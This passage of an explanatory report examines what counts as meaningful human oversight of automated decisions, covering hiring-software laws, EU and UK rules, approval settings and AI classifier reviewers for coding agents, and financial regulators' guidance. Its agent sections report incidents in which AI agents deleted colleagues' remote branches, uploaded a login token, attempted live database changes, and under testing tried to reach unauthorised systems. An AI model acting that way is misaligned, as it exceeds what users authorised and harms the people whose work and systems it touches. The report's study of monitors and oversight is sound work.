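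Cigna's scorecards counted how many claims each doctor cleared every month, so the company could presumably also count how many proposed denials each doctor rejected. For nH Predict, the closest equivalent is how often coordinators extended a stay beyond the prediction, and what happened to those coordinators afterwards. The performance records that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce may show the latter.

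## Hiring software and the legal tests for human involvement

Health insurance laws require a doctor to take part in refusing coverage. In hiring, whether the rules on automated decisions apply to an employer often depends on human involvement. An employer may avoid those rules by saying that a person makes the decisions, so it matters a great deal what the law counts as human involvement.

Suppose 500 people apply for a job, and software ranks their applications from 1 to 500. A recruiter reads the top 20 carefully, invites six people to an interview and sends everyone else a standard rejection. At three minutes per application, reading 20 takes an hour, while reading all 500 would take 25 hours. The employer can truthfully say that a person chose the six, but nobody read the other 480 applications, which were rejected solely because of their rank.

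### New York City's narrow definition

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law covers screening at any stage after a person applies for a job, but not searching a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply.

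"Substantially assist" could describe almost any software that influences a recruiter. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the phrase to three cases:

1. The employer relies only on the tool's "simplified output", such as a score or ranking, and considers nothing else.
2. The employer gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

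The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, noted that employers appear free to use a tool without an audit in any other case. For example, an employer that gives equal weight to the software's score, a written test and work experience does not need an audit, but it would need one if it raised the score's weight to 40% and lowered the others to 30% each. Applicants cannot see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's view of whether it applies.

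The recruiter seems to fall under the first case, because the ranking alone ruled out 480 people. But the employer could say that the ranking only sets the order in which the recruiter reads the CVs, and that the recruiter bases the decision on the CVs themselves.

An employer that accepts that the law applies still does not have to read more applications. Suppose 300 men and 200 women apply, and the software's top 20 contains 14 of the men (4.7%) and six of the women (3%). The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.64 for women. In US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign. If the pattern held across a year's hiring, the employer would have to publish the ratio, but DCWP says Local Law 144 requires no specific action in response. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The employer must tell candidates how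 to request a different selection process if one is available, but it does not have to offer one.

### Why a missing audit proves little

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The resulting study, *Null Compliance* (2024), reports that they found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices.

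These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such software, or may use it in a way that falls outside the definition. It may have posted the audit where the students missed it, or sent its notice by email. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have chosen not to publish its audit. Some of these employers would be complying with the law and others would not, but their websites look the same. The researchers call this "null compliance": outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law because they cannot tell whether the law applies to it.

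The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied an audit, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The students mostly checked employers that recruit Cornell graduates, and did so within months of the law taking effect, so the figures may not describe other employers or later years.

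Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits are below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search. *Null Compliance* cannot prove that employers publish selectively, but they have a motive to do so. An audit with low ratios could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

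The law was meant to help applicants tell fairer employers from less fair ones, which is the kind of information buyers lack in a market for lemons. But Consumer Reports notes in *New Research* that companies essentially decide whether the law covers them. An employer with a bad audit can therefore withhold it and look like the many employers that have nothing to publish.

### The state's audit of the city

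In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the audit's findings, which cover the first two years. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP reviewed the published material of 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

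Those 17 are not proven breaches, but the gap suggests that DCWP was missing possible breaches that were easy to see. Its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. DCWP has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and seeing demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration could show whether a recruiter ever looks at candidates below the top 20, which DCWP cannot learn from a website.

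DCWP also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. To show that the law applies, DCWP would still have to establish how much weight each employer gives to a score.

### The European test

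Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them significantly. In guidelines finalised in 2018, EU data protection regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let an employer avoid the article by having someone click a button. They warned companies against "fabricating human involvement" and said the involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

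Under this test, the recruiter's decisions on the top 20 applications were not solely automated, because the recruiter read them and had the power to accept or reject them. The recruiter had the same power over the other 480 but considered only their rank, so those rejections look solely automated. The guidelines count the loss of a job opportunity as a significant effect.

The rejections could still be legal. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions if the person explicitly consents, if a law authorises them or if they are necessary for a contract. The guidelines give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and has no other practical way to sift them. An employer facing 25 hours of reading would have a weaker case. If it relied on consent or the contract exception, it would also have to let rejected applicants obtain human intervention, give their point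 of view and contest the decision.

Buying the ranking from another company may not avoid Article 22 either. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a software vendor's ranking could be the decision to reject the 480.

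### The Uber and Ola rulings

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether a company's human reviewers were doing enough. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had sued for information about how software managed their work. Uber had closed some of their accounts over alleged fraud. It said its software only flagged suspicious activity, and specialised staff then investigated and decided.

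A lower court had accepted this account in 2021, but the appeal court did not. Uber had not shown what qualifications its staff had or that they had any real influence on the outcome, and nobody had discussed the allegations with the drivers in person. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. In the Ola case, it ordered the company to disclose more about how it profiled drivers, including a score for the probability of fraud.

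The ruling against Uber shows that a company may have to prove what its reviewers do. The recruiter's employer could not rely on a policy stating that "recruiters make all hiring decisions". A log of which files the recruiter opened would be better evidence. It would help the employer defend its choice among the top 20 applicants but weaken its defence for rejecting the other 480.

### The UK, California and Colorado

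The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

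On this wording the 480 rejections still look automated, but the employer faces fewer restrictions than in the EU. The employer no longer needs one of Article 22's three exceptions unless it uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity data. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British employer could therefore reject 480 people by rank alone and review a rejection only if the applicant asks. The low rates of appeal in health insurance suggest that few would ask.

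California's privacy regulator has written the most specific test. Its rules apply to software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

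The recruiter did not look at any other information about the 480, so the software substantially replaced a human decision in their cases. A recruiter who did not know what the score measures would fail the test for the top 20 as well. From 1 January 2027, employers covered by the rules must give notice before using such software for hiring and explain its use on request. They must also let people opt out, unless an exception applies. One exception covers employers that let people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. Another covers hiring tools that only assess a person's ability to do the job, if they work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

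Separate California rules on employment discrimination have applied since October 2025. They cover software that merely "facilitates" a human decision, so they apply to the ranking even if the recruiter reads all 500 files. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes employers' obligations there as increasingly complex. But because the discrimination rules apply regardless of human involvement, employers have no reason to exaggerate that involvement to avoid them.

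Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, including hiring. Legislators postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence such decisions, which would probably include a ranking that leaves 480 applications unread. The employer must give notice, and a rejected applicant can ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. Colorado thus relies mainly on review after the decision, and the recruiter has no duty to open more applications beforehand.

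The tests for whether a person took part in the original decision compare as follows:

| Test | Competence | Information | Authority | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulators' guidelines | "Competence to change the decision" | All the relevant data | "Authority" to change the decision | Before the decision |
| Amsterdam ruling on Uber | Company must show the staff's qualifications | Lack of a conversation with the drivers counted against Uber | Real influence on the outcome | Before the account closes |
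| UK Act of 2025 | Not defined | Not defined, but reliance on profiling matters | Not defined | "In the taking of the decision" |
| California privacy rules | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | Can "make or change the decision" | Before the decision |

No test in the table sets a minimum time per case. A recruiter who opened all 500 files for five seconds each would finish in about 42 minutes and could claim to have seen the relevant information. This would improve the employer's record of human involvement but hardly help the applicants.

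### The UK Parliament's Joint Committee

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed this weakness in September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the "mere presence" of a person in the process does not make human involvement meaningful. The committee argued that a person who reviews an automated outcome should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act within the time available.

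The recruiter's review may not have been independent, because knowing that the software rated the top 20 candidates highest may have influenced how the recruiter read their files. An employer could hide the scores until the recruiter has formed a view, and could also add files from further down the list. Suppose the software wrongly placed 25 strong candidates among the bottom 480. Reading a random 40 of those 480 files would take two more hours and give about an 89% chance of seeing at least one of the 25. If the recruiter recognised that candidate as strong, the employer could discover that the ranking was unreliable.

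The committee heard from academics, campaigners, technology companies and regulators, and its finding is a judgement about what the law should require, not a measurement of how well reviewers perform. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. It also criticises developers for passing legal liability on to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks. Many employers are in this position because they rent ranking tools and cannot inspect how they work.

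Many applicants will also never learn that software ranked them. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee wants organisations to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and to explain what they use it for. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that people should know when AI plays a part in decisions about them. The government can reject these recommendations.

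### Employers' objections to stricter tests

The most practical objection is the volume of applications. An employer that receives 20,000 applications would need 1,000 hours to spend three minutes on each. If it had to do that, it might close applications early, recruit through personal contacts or reject people on a crude rule such as the name of their university. Any of these could be less fair than a good ranking.

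Employers can also point out that human recruiters are biased. New York requires an audit of the software but not of the recruiter who would otherwise screen applications, so an applicant who avoids the software cannot know whether the alternative is fairer. This is a good reason to test both, but it does not justify counting a recruiter as involved in decisions about people whose applications nobody opened.

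A third objection is that broad definitions cover harmless tools. Early drafts of California's privacy rules covered software that was a key factor in a human decision, but the regulator dropped that provision after businesses objected to the cost and breadth. New York's DCWP said it revised its definition during rule-making "to ensure greater focus", after comments from employers, software developers, law firms and advocacy groups. A narrow definition spares employers from auditing a spreadsheet, but it gives them a reason to describe an important tool as a minor one.

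Employers that publish a bad audit take a legal risk that competitors avoid by publishing nothing. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has promised to protect companies that publish audits under a local law. Legislators could reduce this risk by giving employers time to correct a problem they disclose, or by having them send audits to a regulator in confidence. They could also require every employer above a certain size to file a short statement saying whether it ranks applicants by software and what share of applications a person opens. Failing to file would then be a breach in itself, and the statements would at least show how many employers claim an exemption.

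### The six questions

1. **Who reviews?** The recruiter does. California requires someone who can interpret the ranking, and the EU guidelines require someone competent to change the decision. Local Law 144 requires no human reviewer.

2. **When?** The recruiter reads the top 20 before deciding. For everyone else, a review would come only after a rejection, if the applicant asks for one and the law provides for it.

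3. **What share of cases?** A person examines 4% of the applications, all of them selected by the software. None of these laws sets a minimum share, but the EU and California tests treat the unread 96% differently from the rest.

4. **With what time and information?** The recruiter spends three minutes on each opened file and has the whole application. For the others, the recruiter sees only a rank.

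5. **With what power?** The recruiter can invite anyone on the list, including number 500. After the Uber ruling, an employer in the Netherlands should expect to show that its staff really use such power.

6. **Who checks the reviewer, and who publishes the findings?** In New York an independent auditor checks the software's results by sex and race, and the employer publishes a summary if it accepts that the law applies. Nobody has to check how often the recruiter departs from the ranking.

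## Approval settings in AI agents used at work

Hiring software gives a recruiter a finished ranking, whereas people who work with AI agents can review each action the software takes and may have to approve dozens or hundreds a day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so most of the evidence on approvals comes from coding agents.

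### How an agent asks permission

Suppose an engineer at the lender asks a coding agent to fix a fault in the online application form. The agent reads the code, edits a file, runs the tests and downloads a missing component from the internet. Each action goes through the same steps:

1. The agent proposes the action, for example a command that runs the tests.
2. The surrounding software compares the proposal with rules set by the maker, the employer and the engineer. It runs the action, blocks it or holds it for approval.
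3. If the software holds the action, the engineer sees the command and accepts or refuses it.
4. The agent carries out an accepted action. After a refusal, it tries another way or asks what to do.

The engineer can also let the agent run and interrupt it while it works, as a human on the loop.

Engineers can usually approve similar commands in advance. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* gives the example of a command that builds a program. Approving its opening words also approves variants of the command, but not the separate command that deploys the program. Choosing "Always Allow" saves the approval for future sessions, so one click can approve hundreds of commands that nobody reads.

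Many agents also work inside a sandbox, which limits the files and internet addresses they can reach. Mistakes inside it do less damage, so makers let the agent do more there without asking.

### Similar labels, different permissions

Four widely used coding agents each have settings under which a person, a second AI or nobody reviews the agent's actions. The table draws on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), Microsoft's guide and Cursor's *Run Modes*.

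| | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Codex (OpenAI) | Copilot in VS Code (Microsoft) | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews | Manual | Ask for approval | Manual permissions | Allowlist |
| What still runs unasked | Reading files | Reading and editing project files, routine commands | Read-only and sandboxed commands, and anything a rule or saved approval covers | Listed actions, and commands in the sandbox if it is on |
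| A second AI reviews | Auto mode | Auto-review | Assisted permissions | Auto-review |
| Nobody reviews | Bypass permissions | Full access | Allow all | Run Everything |
| Usual starting point | Auto mode | Ask for approval | Manual permissions | Auto-review |

Under Claude Code's "Manual" setting, the lender's engineer would normally have to approve the edit, the tests and the download. Under Codex's "Ask for approval", the engineer would have to approve only the download. In both cases, the lender could say that an engineer approves what the AI does. Microsoft warns users that "Manual doesn't mean that every command prompts." In Anthropic's browser agent, by contrast, "Manual" means the agent pauses for approval before each action.

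The settings without review differ too. Copilot's "Allow all" leaves any sandbox in place, while Codex's "Full access" switches it off.

Labels can also change meaning within months. In spring 2026, "Autopilot" was a Copilot permission level that GitHub (2026) said let agents "approve their own actions". In current Copilot sessions, Autopilot only makes the agent keep working without new instructions, and a separate setting governs approvals. If an employer banned Autopilot in April, that ban would no longer cover agents approving their own actions.

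### Who chooses the setting

The user normally picks the setting from a menu, but the employer can narrow the choice. Since June 2026, for example, employers have been able to stop staff from skipping Copilot's permission prompts altogether, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026). An employer can also mark a tool as ineligible for automatic approval, which removes "Allow all" from Copilot's menu, but Microsoft explains that a saved approval or the AI reviewer can still let that tool run without asking anyone.

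The maker of an AI agent chooses its default approval setting. Claude Code used to start in Manual, but on 14 August 2026 Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). It has since extended this to interactive sessions on every plan. Organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual. A company that never chose a setting could therefore have moved from human approval to automated review without deciding to, although Anthropic promised to email the administrators of large customers first.

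A Cursor user complained of a similar problem in *Run mode not respected*, a thread on the company's forum, saying that a pre-ticked box on a single approval prompt had switched the whole program to Auto-review. Cursor conceded that the design was not clear enough about consent, but said that Auto-review still checks risky commands.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not increase with its abilities. The permission menus support this, since the same model can run under any of their settings.

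### How often people approve and interrupt

For its February study, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies build on its models. Among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes.

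Experience may not explain all of this. Reaching 750 sessions in five months takes about five a day, so the most experienced users were also unusually heavy users and may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have changed a setting they never wanted. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention.

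Among agents built by other companies, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks involved a person in some way, compared with only 67% on the most complex. Claude judged this from the context of each action and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

When Claude Code asks for permission, people nearly always give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the acceptance rate at 93%, and by August 2026 the company reported 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command.

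OpenAI's figures describe a different arrangement. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company:

- 9,280 actions stay in the sandbox and need no approval.
- 720 would leave the sandbox. Under manual approval, each would interrupt the user.
- An AI reviewer approves 713 of the 720 and refuses seven.
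- After four of the refusals, Codex finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it asks the user.

Reading all 720 requests would take three hours at 15 seconds each, and the reviewer judged only about one in a hundred worth refusing, which helps explain why people stop reading them.

### Tired reviewers or experienced monitors

A 97% acceptance rate, like any low override rate, does not prove that people approve without looking. A test has to include requests known to be dangerous to tell careful reviewers from careless ones.

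Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

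People caught six of the commands that auto mode missed. Requiring a person to approve every command in addition to using auto mode would therefore have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, but it would also have restored all the interruptions.

The testers had less to lose than engineers working on their employer's systems, so real users may do better than 13.6%. But low stakes don't easily explain the fall during long sessions, because the stakes were equally low throughout. The fall is also consistent with the lemons argument, which implies that reviewers give each case less attention as the cases mount up. Anthropic also benefits commercially from fewer interruptions, and it reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. An employer could run the same test on its own staff, much as AESIA recommends with its "forced errors".

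The more favourable reading is that experienced users stop approving small steps and start watching the work as a whole. In February Anthropic took the rise in interruptions as a sign of "active monitoring". It argued that people need to be able to step in when it matters, and that a rule requiring them to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, though some may do so only because they want a different design.

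The Decoder, however, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves in 14%. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but many interruptions had nothing to do with risk.

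The evidence that people rubber-stamp approvals is stronger than the evidence that they monitor agents well. Anthropic tested whether people catch a dangerous command when a prompt shows it to them, and they mostly did not. Neither of its studies tested whether people who merely watch an agent would catch one. Anthropic's objection to mandatory approval of every action is convincing, but employers still lack evidence that watching works better.

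### The deleted branches at Anthropic

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. In one, an agent deleted remote git branches after misinterpreting an instruction. Git tracks changes to code, and a branch is a separate line of work. Remote branches are on a shared server, so deleting them can remove colleagues' work. The damage was tiny compared with the break-in at Hugging Face, but an ordinary employer is much more likely to face a mistake like this one.

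Anthropic gives a version of the case adapted from the log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on one computer. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. In other entries, one agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and another attempted changes to a live database.

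At the time, a Claude Code user could approve commands by hand, switch the prompts off or set up a sandbox. Anthropic added auto mode, in which a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, applies new approval rules:

- What the user asked for is authorised. Anything the agent chose on its own is not.
- Irreversible mass deletion and changes to shared resources that the agent did not create need clear authorisation.
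- A vague request such as "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch.

Under these rules, the software should block the deletion and tell the agent to find a safer way. Anthropic later let the classifier check for unsaved work before commands that could discard it.

The company's account leaves out the date, how much work was lost and whether anyone recovered it. It also does not establish whether a person had approved the command. If somebody had, the incident is an example of rubber-stamping. If the user had switched the approval prompts off, it better illustrates the danger of working without any review.

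The new rules would not catch every such mistake. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions, and it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. The agent made a similar error with the branches.

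Anthropic changed its approval rules without waiting for a law, as supporters of company discretion would expect. It also had a commercial reason, since the change made the product less tiresome to use.

### Automated reviewers in place of people

Auto mode lets Claude Code read files and edit the project without review. Most other actions, including many commands and anything that reaches the internet, go to the classifier. A quick check first flags anything doubtful, and a slower one then reasons about the flagged actions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted this increase in return for fewer needless blocks. Other makers could reasonably choose a different balance, and no outside rule sets a limit.

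A person still decides some cases. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Cursor prompts the user if the classifier blocks an action that the agent still judges sensible. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex keeps the same sandbox and approval policy, and only the reviewer changes.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own settings and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

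An automated reviewer may therefore protect a company better than a tired engineer does, but it is not human oversight, which has to be a deliberate human activity. The title of OpenAI's paper acknowledges the difference with the phrase "without synchronous human oversight". An engineer watching an agent in auto mode is on the loop, but the agent keeps working after the engineer goes home, when nobody is.

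People can still oversee the work at other points by writing the rules, approving the plan or inspecting the result. Nuro, the driverless vehicle company, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and its engineers review the code changes in the morning. The engineers do not approve the commands that the agents run overnight, which could include one that deletes a shared branch.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduces an AI reviewer that can do part of that final inspection too, by approving proposed changes to a shared program. GitHub leaves this off by default and lets each organisation decide whether to turn it on. If an employer turned it on and required no other approval, one AI could write a change and another could approve it before any person had read it.

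Agents can also stop on their own to ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and called such pauses an important kind of oversight. Like Waymo's requests for remote assistance, these pauses depend on the software detecting its own uncertainty. Auto mode now nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask, which weakens a safeguard that Anthropic had recommended to other developers in February.

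Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In an earlier post, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who was carefully approving every action. A lender could sensibly use auto mode for the layout of its application form and require an engineer's approval for anything that touches customer records, but it should not describe both arrangements as having a human in the loop.

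### The six questions

| Question | A person approves | An automated reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | The employee using the agent | A second AI model; the employee gets the few cases passed on |
| When? | Before any action that the rules hold back | At the same point; people may inspect the finished work later |
| What share of cases? | 7.2% of actions in OpenAI's illustration | People see 0.03% in the same illustration |
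| With what time and information? | As long as the employee cares to spend; the command and its target | Claude Code's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations |
| With what power? | Can refuse an action, interrupt the agent or change the setting | Can block an action; the employee can usually switch to another setting |
| Who checks the reviewer, and who publishes the findings? | The maker can measure acceptance rates and chooses whether to publish them | The maker and testers it hires, such as Apollo Research; the maker chooses what to publish |

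Anthropic and OpenAI have published more about human intervention than the driverless car companies were willing to tell Senator Markey, but the two AI companies' figures are not comparable. People accept 97% of requests in Anthropic's figure, while an AI reviewer accepts 99% in OpenAI's. Comparing two human acceptance rates could also mislead, because a maker's rate would fall if it stopped asking about harmless commands, even though its users were no more careful. Any standard for agents would have to define what counts as a permission request before employers could use these rates to compare products.

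## Financial regulators who prefer accountability to a definition of oversight

In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, questioned the human in the loop as a tool for governing AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important, as Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026). On this view, someone at the bank must answer for what the AI does, whether or not a person checks its individual decisions.

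### A bank where nobody reads the applications

Suppose a British bank's lending model decides 10,000 applications a day, each within milliseconds, and no person reviews them. The bank's chief risk officer answers for the model in three respects:

- **Limits.** The model may not lend anyone more than £25,000. It normally approves 60% of applications, and it stops if it has approved more than 70% over the past hour.
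- **Testing.** Staff who did not build the model try it on difficult and deliberately faulty applications before launch and after every change.
- **Shutdown.** The chief risk officer can switch the model off and go back to an older scoring system.

One morning a data supplier starts sending annual incomes in a field meant for monthly ones. Applicants' incomes appear twelve times higher, and the model approves 90% of applications. At 1,250 applications an hour, that is 375 extra loans, worth £3 million if the average loan is £8,000. The limit stops the model within the hour. Without it, the bank would lend an extra £24 million over an eight-hour day. The limit works whether or not a reviewer with 14 seconds per file notices the odd incomes, because it relies on a count of approvals.

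The limit does much less to help people the model wrongly refuses. A fault that turned away 20 good applicants a day would change the approval rate by only 0.2 percentage points and set off no alarm. The bank would also lose little money, so the chief risk officer would have less reason to look for the fault.

### Why officials resist a single definition

The draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which came three weeks after the officials' remarks, contains the fullest official case for flexibility. Part of that case is about scale. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains that an AI agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. A person who spends 15 seconds on each of 300 steps needs an hour and a quarter to check one task. For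 agents, the FSB therefore favours a human in command over approval of individual decisions.

The right form of oversight also varies with the use. The FSB suggests that a human approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as whether to pay a health insurance claim. For algorithmic trading, it gives the example of a switch that shuts the system down.

The FSB also warns against assuming that a human presence makes oversight effective. I think this is the best reason to prefer accountability. If a rule requires a person to approve every loan, a bank can comply by hiring people and giving them 14 seconds per file. An executive who must answer for bad loans has a reason to check whether those people catch anything, and to pay for testing if they do not. Accountability also puts the blame on someone who could have changed the system, which makes it harder to use a junior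 reviewer as a moral crumple zone.

In an FSB case study of a large life insurance company, testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The company discovered this behavior during testing, before it had to rely on a reviewer to notice it.

### Twelve practices on a menu

The FSB published the final version of its report on 15 October 2026. According to Turner (2026), in *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*, it keeps the twelve practices voluntary and adds material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The June draft arranged the practices in three groups:

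- **Practices 1 to 4** concern the whole organisation. The board sets the direction for AI, and the organisation assigns responsibilities, includes AI in its risk management and keeps its skills and policies up to date.
- **Practices 5 to 10** concern each use of AI. The organisation assesses the risk, chooses a suitable model, looks after the data, works out how far it can explain the results, tests performance and arranges human oversight.
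- **Practices 11 and 12** concern cyber security and the companies that supply the AI.

In the draft, the FSB called this a "menu" and said it did not intend to set an international standard or prescribe one approach. It wanted the practices to suit every type of financial institution, with stronger measures for large, interconnected ones and for critical functions, and it expected to revise them as AI changes. The FSB could not have imposed a binding standard in any case, because its charter gives its decisions no legal force.

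The American Bankers Association welcomed this approach as proportionate and focused on outcomes. But the approach also lets a bank choose the cheaper options, and customers cannot tell which ones it chose.

### Six forms of human oversight

Practice 10 asks for "appropriate and effective human oversight" that takes account of the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use. The June draft lists six common forms, most of which the bank in the example could use:

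| Form | What people do | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Nobody does this |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from an AI that helps monitor the system | The bank could add this |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Staff could take applications on which the model has low confidence |
| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | The chief risk officer does this |
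| Kill switch | Halt the AI or restrict what it does | The chief risk officer can do this |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against the AI's decisions | UK law lets refused applicants ask for human intervention |

The bank therefore has three of the six forms, although nobody reads an application before the model decides it. The FSB also uses "human on the loop" more loosely than usual, since the person does not have to watch while the AI works.

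The draft's recommendations on the quality of oversight are stricter. Overseers need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and the organisation should assess whether their oversight works. The FSB recommends rewarding staff for the quality of their reviews, whereas Cigna's scorecards counted how many claims each doctor cleared. It also recommends recording when people override the AI and investigating reviewers who always agree with it. For agents that move money, it suggests requiring human approval for transactions above a certain value. Even where machines do most of the monitoring, institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability".

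These are sensible answers to several of the six questions, but the FSB sets no numbers, so each bank decides how many cases to sample and what override rate signals a problem.

### When is it reasonable to rely on the AI?

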